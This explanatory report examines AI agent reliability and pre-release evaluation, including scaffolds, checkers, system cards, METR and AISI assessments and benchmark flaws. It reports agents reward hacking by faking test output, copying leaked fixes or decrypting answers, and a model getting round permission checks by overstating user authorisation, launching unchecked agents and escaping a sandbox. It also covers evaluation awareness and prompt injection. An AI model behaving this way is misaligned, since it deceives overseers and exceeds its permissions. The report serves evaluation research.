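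Most work lacks several of these features. Someone fixing a bug doesn't know the steps in advance, the next step may depend on any file in the project, and two correct patches may not share a single line, so counting identical answers wouldn't work. Meyerson and colleagues tested execution and mostly left insight, such as devising the strategy, to future work. They also acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. For a task this regular, having the model write that program would take much less computation than a million votes.

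Even in this puzzle, a few moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had given one wrong answer more often than the right one at any step, the whole run would probably have failed.

Splitting a job into pieces also does little good unless something corrects mistakes in the pieces. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting as the most effective way to improve reliability, and estimate that it could raise DeepSeek V3's success on their longest tasks from 80% to 93%. But 93% is the model's success rate on a single short task. If a long job took four such tasks, all four would succeed only about 74% of the time. With a perfect check and one retry for each failed task, that would rise to 98%, provided the retries were independent.

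### What a checker adds

A checker can be a set of tests, a fixed rule, another model or a person. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones. For 100 results, this gives:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 57 | 3 |
| Wrong results | 4 | 36 |

The accepted work is about 93% correct (57 of 61), and the checker rejects 39% of results. In general, if the checker accepts a share a of correct results and a share b of wrong ones,

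share of accepted work that is correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The same checker is much less useful with a weaker model. If the agent is right only 10% of the time, just 51% of the results the checker accepts are correct, because many more wrong results get past it.

Shared mistakes also make checking less effective. Suppose half of the first agent's wrong results come from misreading the request, and the checker misreads it the same way and accepts them all. The checker then accepts 22 wrong results instead of 4, and only 72% of the accepted work is correct. Adding a second model as a checker may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors.

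The scaffold can retry rejected work, but repeated attempts give wrong results more chances to pass the check. Agent B would need an average of 1.6 attempts per task, and its accepted work would remain 93% correct. Agent A would keep producing wrong results on its four impossible tasks. If each wrong result has a 10% chance of passing, one will pass within five attempts on 41% of those tasks, and only about 79% of A's accepted work will be correct. A scaffold should therefore stop after a few rejections and report that the task is unsolved.

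Checks that bring in new information are the most useful. A survey of long tasks by Chen and colleagues reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. Running a program provides such evidence. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that three open-weight models had roughly twice the odds of solving a coding task when they ran tests after their last edit. This is a correlation, and agents may be more likely to reach a final test on tasks that are going well.

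The agent must not be able to tamper with the check. In the original SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues could pass a task without fixing anything by replacing the program that runs Python code with a script that prints "PASSED". Their revised version tests each patch on a clean copy of the system.

### Added memory

Khanal and colleagues also tested a memory scaffold, which let the agent write notes and included them in every later prompt. It did not improve the average partial-credit score of any of the ten models on tasks longer than 30 minutes. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and the score of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 0.71 to 0.58. They count six models as harmed and four as unaffected, although only four of the ten scores fell by more than 0.03.

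They attribute the losses to the overhead of keeping notes, which used up some of the agent's limited steps and took up more of its context window as the notes grew. The simpler scaffold already gave the model the history of the run, so the notes may have mostly repeated it.

Memory can help a lot when the model would otherwise lose important information. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, for example, GPT-6 Astra lost its reasoning when the scaffold did not preserve it.

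### The same model in several scaffolds

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the same 642 coding tasks. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
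| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

The scaffold mattered most for the weakest model. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, while GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 with every scaffold. The scaffold also affected token use. Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task with Pi as with mini-swe-agent. However, the two stronger models solved nearly all the tasks, so a better scaffold could not have raised their scores much.

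Earlier comparisons found much larger differences. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined public SWE-bench Verified results from 2023 to 2025. Among models that appeared with more than one scaffold, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine scaffolds, the gap was 29.8 points. Different teams submitted these results at different times, so some of the gap may reflect how much effort each team made.

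Newer models seem to depend less on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores varied across scaffolds by 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only about 4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 combined. It also found that complicated scaffolds were not consistently better than simple ones. In February, METR (2026) found no significant difference between its own general-purpose scaffolds and the model developers' coding products when it measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

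Even a fairly recent model can perform worse in a scaffold that doesn't suit it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a coding scaffold and 34% in a general one. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that changing the scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. Developers therefore need to test a scaffold with their own model and tasks to know whether it is an improvement.

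### Why teams of agents check less

Dividing work among agents can leave no agent checking the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

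The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a more capable model did not consistently make a safer team. These scores reflect which of two conflicting goals the agents favoured, so they do not mean that teams are worse at programming.

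In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on patient data, and so less likely to discover that it missed cases. When an agent in a team did discover missed cases, it was less likely than a single agent to try to fix the program, often because the fault lay outside its assigned part. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

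That adjustment relies on labels from a language model that had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced the labels. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. Together, these steps raised the sepsis score by 32 points over an ordinary team. Making one coder responsible for safety added 26 points on its own, and writing down the requirements added 15. The written requirements seem to have made the agents more cautious, though they did not lead to more testing. All the agents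 ran on Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

### From producing an answer to recognising one

If the check is always right and failures do no harm, the main limit on retries is the compute they use. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each independent attempt needs a thousand attempts on average to succeed, which may be worthwhile for a computer-checked proof.

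Retries can't make up for a checker that accepts too many wrong results, and a weaker model needs a better checker. For 99% of accepted results to be correct, an agent that is right 60% of the time needs a checker that is 66 times as likely to accept a correct result as a wrong one. An agent that is right 10% of the time needs one that is 891 times as likely.

Repairs therefore move the limit from producing a good answer to recognising one. Even in programming, where checks are unusually good, METR's reviewers would have rejected many patches that passed every test. An agent that retried until its tests passed would still produce such patches. A person can catch some of what the tests miss, but the agent can then deliver reliable work only as fast as the person can review it.

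## Which tests are run before release, and what do they measure?

A developer has to decide whether a model is safe to release before seeing how customers' agents behave. To inform that decision, the developer runs a set of tests, called a pre-deployment evaluation, on the finished or nearly finished model and publishes the results in a document known as a system card.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to about 210 pages. It has long chapters on dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and scores for useful work, but none of its section headings is about whether an agent that completes a task once will complete it again.

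### From snapshot to system card

During training, Anthropic saves copies of the model called snapshots, and most results in the card come from the final ones. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model can do even where the released version would refuse.

Testers then choose a scaffold and try to bring out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. A higher effort setting does not always help. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at first listed "max effort" as the model's best setting on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Two days later Anthropic corrected this to "high effort".

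The number of attempts and the computing budget also affect the result. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. *How good is Mythos?* reports that results on the range vary considerably with the number of tokens a model may use. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 of the range's 32 steps in the best of its ten attempts. An attacker who can keep trying might achieve that result, but the average of all ten attempts would be a better estimate of what to expect from one.

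After the runs, testers read the transcripts, which record what the agent did. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

Transcripts can also show whether a model is deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing this.

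The developer compares the results with thresholds in its own safety policy. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

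Such comparisons involve a lot of judgement. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for one of Anthropic's manipulation thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and the people being influenced were simulated.

The judgements affect which safeguards a model has and who can use it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos.

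Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. METR, an outside tester, focuses on whether models can speed up or take over AI research. Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the AI Security Institute contributed cyber range tests. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce and examines models for national-security risks.

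### Why danger and safe use need opposite estimates

If a model fails to produce a working cyberattack in ten independent attempts, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its chance of success per attempt is below 26%. A model with a 26% chance would fail all ten attempts 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so an attacker who used it ten times would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

Now suppose an agent handles ten refunds correctly. By the same reasoning, its true success rate could be as low as 74%, and at that rate it would get five refunds in a row right only 22% of the time. For n runs with the same outcome, the limits at 95% confidence are

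highest plausible success rate after n failures = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

lowest plausible success rate after n successes = 0.05^(1/n).

To show that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, testers would need 299 successes without a single failure.

Ruling out danger requires an estimate that the model's true ability is unlikely to exceed, while approving an agent to handle refunds requires an estimate that its performance is unlikely to fall below. These two purposes require different choices at nearly every stage of testing.

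| Choice | To rule out danger | To approve a use |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Without safeguards | As customers will receive it |
| Scaffold | The best that testers can build | The one the customer will use |
| Repeated runs | One success is enough (pass@k) | Every run must succeed (pass^k) |
| Runs with cheating | Count as successes | Count as failures |

METR found, for example, that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. A model that can break into the test may well have a dangerous ability, so excluding the runs in which it cheated could make an upper estimate too low. But those runs are worthless to a customer who wants the job done.

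According to its cards, Anthropic tests Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to learn what ordinary users will experience.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Anthropic had people with relevant expertise use Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Both were presumably stand-ins for more dangerous work.

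Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

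This is good evidence that the model saves experts time, but weaker evidence of the most they could do with it. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to particular products and tools, so the same model might have produced better plans with better tools. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but asks what result would have crossed it.

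A test can also be too easy to give an upper estimate of a model's abilities. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test that Anthropic also uses. A perfect score shows that a model can do the tasks in the test, but it might also be able to do harder ones.

### METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2

METR had a similar problem when it tried to find the limits of models at AI research. In June, it gave 38 hard software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. It could not, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to establish one by testing alone.

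Assessments have since relied more on information from the developer. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR relied primarily on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and what it knew about earlier models. It also had ten business days to run its own tests and could see the model's reasoning. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks in the same amount of time and did not aim to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

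METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 in much the same way. It could send the model tasks through an API, the connection outside software uses to reach a model, and Anthropic again answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for interview. METR's observations date from 23 September, 47 days before the release. In a later report, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that Anthropic trained the model further afterwards.

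METR concluded that the model was a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a strong result in Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, the model-training contest, and on what Anthropic had told it. METR also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

The speedrun supports the first conclusion well, because a program can time the result and compare it with an earlier model's. It supports the second much less. A model could be excellent at speeding up a training program and still choose poor research questions, or it could have abilities that the speedrun doesn't test. METR's doubt about full automation is therefore an informed judgement that isn't based on a measured limit.

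METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version in the system card. METR's terms have varied between projects in 2026.

| What METR examined | What it could see | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The model with its raw reasoning, a "railfree" version, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve it |
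| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model, answers to a questionnaire, an interview | Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off |
| Part of Anthropic's August risk report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact it |
| AI research at Anthropic in October | Internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions to the review. Anthropic used its right to redact much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions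 about risk and describe which ones depended on the missing evidence, but outside readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

METR refers readers of the Mythos 5.2 summary to a later assessment, which draws on far more internal information. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the assessment's central estimate is that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research.

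This is compatible with METR's doubts about full automation, since a model can double the pace of a research group that still needs people. It is also relevant to a lower threshold in Anthropic's policy, a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz cites the same assessment and disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the relevant part of its policy.

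### Scores for useful work

When developers launch a model, they feature its scores for useful work most prominently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a score of 41.3% at high effort on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects. No other model in the comparison scored above 21.3%. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%. That score includes partial credit and covers only tasks that can run offline, so the model probably completed a smaller share of the tasks in full.

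Which model ranks first can depend on the measure. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the grading criteria, the most of any model listed. But another model that met only 61.2% had a higher Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons (1800, against 1785 for Fable 5.2).

Anthropic generally ran its own models with their safeguards on for these results, which is appropriate for estimating what a customer will get. Comparisons with other companies' models are less certain because, according to the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic generally takes their figures from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, so the models may have had different scaffolds, budgets or numbers of attempts.

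### What is missing about dependability

A customer who wants to use Fable 5.2 for freelance work would need to know how its 41.3% is spread over projects and runs. If the model always completes the same 41.3% of projects, its pass^5 is also 41.3%, but if it has the same 41.3% chance on every project, its pass^5 is about 1%. Anthropic's launch table has a single percentage for the test, which fits either case.

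The executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card also gives no pass^k for any agent task, no number of runs per task, and no measure of how much results vary from run to run. It uses the phrase "within error bars" for one test of factual questions, but this does not supply the missing information. Error bars usually describe uncertainty about an average, which can be known very precisely even if an agent succeeds at random.

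Developers that already run each task several times to get an average could also publish the share of tasks that succeeded every time, with little extra testing. ShellBench, an independent test of everyday assistant work, reports this share based on three runs per task.

Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification about its tests of behaviour: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". By the formula for n identical outcomes, a model with no failures in 100 independent cases could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, even if future cases resemble the tests. The same caution applies to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in one set of difficult or impossible tasks.

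### Looking for harmful side effects

An agent can complete a job and still delete a file, get around a permission check or report work it has not done. Developers look for such behaviour in staged situations, in training records, and in employees' use of the model before release.

In these tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic judges that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own.

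These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a completion is a single model output, a long run may contain hundreds. At exactly 0.01% per completion, with incidents spread evenly, a run of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of at least one incident. The true figure is probably lower because the rate is below 0.01% and incidents are likely to cluster, although monitoring may miss some. A rate per completed job would be much more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised.

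The summary gives no separate rate for unrequested destructive actions, such as deleting data. It reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The Mythos 5.2 card has sections on sandbox escapes, impossible tasks, and whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, where programmers download code.

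Staged tests are also less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises them. In 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. In writing about a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledges that reliably finding the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging".

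### Resistance to malicious instructions

An attacker can try to take control of an agent by putting instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads, such as an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Researchers call this prompt injection. Tests for it usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

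Anthropic tests resistance to attacks separately for coding, computer use and web browsing, and also has outsiders attack the model. It calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of such attacks, in the summary of the Fable 5.1 card. This ranks the model against earlier Claude models but doesn't show how often attacks still succeed. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, a comparison that covers harmful requests more broadly.

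Customers need to know the attack success rate because small risks add up over repeated attacks, as they do over the steps of a long task. If each hostile page has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an agent that encounters a thousand of them has a 63% chance of obeying at least one. A determined attacker can also keep rewording an attack until it works, so a rate measured on a fixed list of attacks understates the risk. Before approving an agent to read emails from strangers, a company would therefore need an upper estimate of the attack success rate after many varied attempts, measured with the same safeguards and permissions the agent will have in use.

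## How far can the results of these tests be trusted?

A test can overstate an agent's ability when its check accepts wrong work or the agent finds the answers instead of working them out. It can understate that ability when a task is broken or the agent runs out of tokens. One score can contain both kinds of error, and they may not cancel out.

### Too few runs

An agent with no failures in testing may simply not have had enough chances to fail. As in the example of the ten refunds, the highest plausible failure rate p after n clean, independent runs is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

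(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n.

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 clean runs, and for 0.1% they need about 3,000. The rule slightly overstates the upper limit for very small tests. After ten clean runs, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

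The agent also has to be much better than the limit to pass such a test reliably. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs would still fail at least once in about a quarter of 300-run tests. If the testers allow one failure, they need about 470 runs to support the same 1% limit.

Repeating the same tasks is an easy way to reach 300 runs, but it doesn't give 300 independent results. Suppose testers run 50 tasks six times each without a failure. If the agent always gets the same result on a given task, the repeats add nothing to the estimate for new tasks, and the highest plausible failure rate is 3/50, or 6%. If all 300 runs were independent, it would be 3/300, or 1%. The right figure is usually between the two, and probably nearer 6%, since Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs in METR's data had the same outcome in 83% of cases.

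Repeated runs show whether an agent can do a particular task every time, which a single run cannot. But an agent that succeeds in all six runs of a task could still have a 39% failure rate on it. A company needs results from many runs of the same job if the agent will do that job every day, or from many different tasks if its work is varied.

Chance is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but choosing the best of several results pushes scores up. If a developer tries ten settings on 50 tasks, and every setting has a true success rate of 60%, the best of the ten will score about 71% on average, assuming their errors are independent. Statistical tests guard against this. *Measuring what matters*, the Oxford Internet Institute's review of language-model benchmarks, warns that without such tests many reported wins could be due to chance.

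More tasks and a stated margin of error would make the results more trustworthy, but long tasks are expensive to build and run. METR needs at least one to two weeks to complete and check about 1,000 runs. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most for METR's 2025 time horizons. No current test can show that an agent fails fewer than one in a thousand day-long tasks, because that would take about 3,000 different tasks and nobody has that many.

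### Faulty tasks and faulty checks

Running a test more times doesn't help if the test itself is wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular agent benchmarks against two requirements. First, an agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Second, the check should accept the result only if the agent solved the task. Seven benchmarks had problems with the first requirement and seven with the second.

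On τ-bench, the customer-service test, an agent that did nothing scored 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Some of the simulated customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent refuses. In these cases the test checks only whether the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty reply also passes. The do-nothing agent would also look perfectly dependable, because its pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for every k.

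This fault inflates the scores of weak agents more than strong ones, since a strong agent earns the same points by correctly refusing. Other faults can inflate strong agents' scores too. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, the tests are in a password-protected archive on the agent's own computer, and an agent can overwrite them without the password and score 100%. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, ran each program on random numbers but never varied the size or layout of the data, so it overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

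Faults in a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. Changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one agent's browser score by 28 points.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for people who build benchmarks and tried it on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns something from the delay. CVE-Bench detected this attack only by searching the database's log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query. Fixing this and a second fault reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points.

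Benchmark builders can also look for odd patterns in the results. An easy task that agents always fail may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut. Stanford AI Lab used statistics of this kind to flag questions in nine benchmarks for expert review, and up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. That figure doesn't show how many flawed questions the method missed.

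Outside reviews help people who use benchmark scores but don't build the tests. Stewart (2026) explains in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI launched its Benchmark Reviews in October 2026 to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the latest verdicts in the same publication: one benchmark was verified, three were flawed, and four had too little public information for even a specialist reviewer to judge. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common faults are in general.

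A verdict can also go out of date as agents improve. The same month, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break one of Epoch AI's benchmarks, which uses board games.

### Leaked answers and reward hacking

An agent with web access can sometimes look up the answers to its test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers had leaked into papers, blog posts and discussions of code. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 also recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

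The largest recent audit of such behaviour is *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI. It examined 3,810 runs that had passed their tasks on five benchmarks. A program first searched each run's record for warning signs, such as commands that read a project's history or contact outside websites. A language model then judged whether the agent had earned the pass, and a second model tried to prove the first one wrong. If the two disagreed, another model decided.

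Luo and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking only if the record showed how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. The most common method on SWE-bench Pro was to find the programmers' later fix in the project's stored history and copy it. The table covers tasks that each model passed. A task counts as hacked if any passing run on it was hacked.

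| Model | Passed tasks | Hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Fable 5 has a higher raw score than Fable 5.1 on this set, 49 tasks to 36. But only 13 of Fable 5's tasks were free of confirmed hacking, compared with 32 of Fable 5.1's, so ranking the two by raw score alone gives the wrong order.

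The sharp fall in hacking among the newest models may not mean that they are more honest. Luo and colleagues decline to attribute it to better alignment. They used records from existing tests, in which some agents could reach the project history or the internet and others perhaps could not. Zero hacked tasks out of 96 is also compatible with a true rate of about 3%, by the rule of three.

Hacking rates vary just as much between tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol hacked 13% of the tasks it passed. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier METR study in which the model o3 hacked 30.4% of its runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because the agent could see the scoring program in the first set. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 text games, found that a model's hacking in one setting did not predict its hacking in another. A low hacking rate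 on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on another.

Detecting hacked runs depends heavily on judgement. When two of the Scale AI researchers labelled 39 runs as legitimate, hacked, or unearned for some other reason, they agreed on 31. The automatic judges matched them on all 31, but that comparison leaves out the hard cases, the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current methods underdeveloped because they often rely on a language model reading the record afterwards. Planting a loophole in advance makes it clear whether the agent used it, but doesn't show whether the agent used loopholes that nobody planted.

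After finding the hacked runs, testers still have to decide how to score them, and that choice can affect the result more than anything else in the test. METR (2026) calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
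| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The first method underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and the last overestimates it if it could not. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The best remedy for hacking is to close the loophole and rerun the test. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developer, Poolside, found all four agent benchmarks it used were open to some hacking. Poolside deleted the leaked history from the tasks, and a model and human reviewers checked the new runs and found no significant hacking.

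A repair to a test can look complete when it isn't. In one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked the command an agent had used to read protected material, and replaying that command no longer worked. But when they ran new agents on the repaired task, an agent in one of the seven attempts found another copy elsewhere in the system, so they had to remove it and test again. In another task, three models had downloaded a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. When each model made three new attempts with the internet blocked, Fable 5 passed once and the others never did, so the original passes had greatly exaggerated what these agents could do.

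Luo and colleagues tested their repairs on only three tasks, and blocking the internet is not an option for an agent whose job is to search the web.

### Too little time, or the wrong settings

Weak elicitation, usually caused by a limit on tokens, makes a model look less capable than it is. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 2026 the best models' estimated 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when testers raised the budget for each cybersecurity task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

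The token limit matters because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for a week of work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the agent appears to lack the skill for them. The budget can also change how fast agents appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

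Outside cybersecurity, the effect of allowing more tokens depends on the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 far more tokens than testers usually allow.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
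| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two coding tests rose little, partly because the usual token budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely rose with over 600 times as many tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when it gets weak feedback or none.

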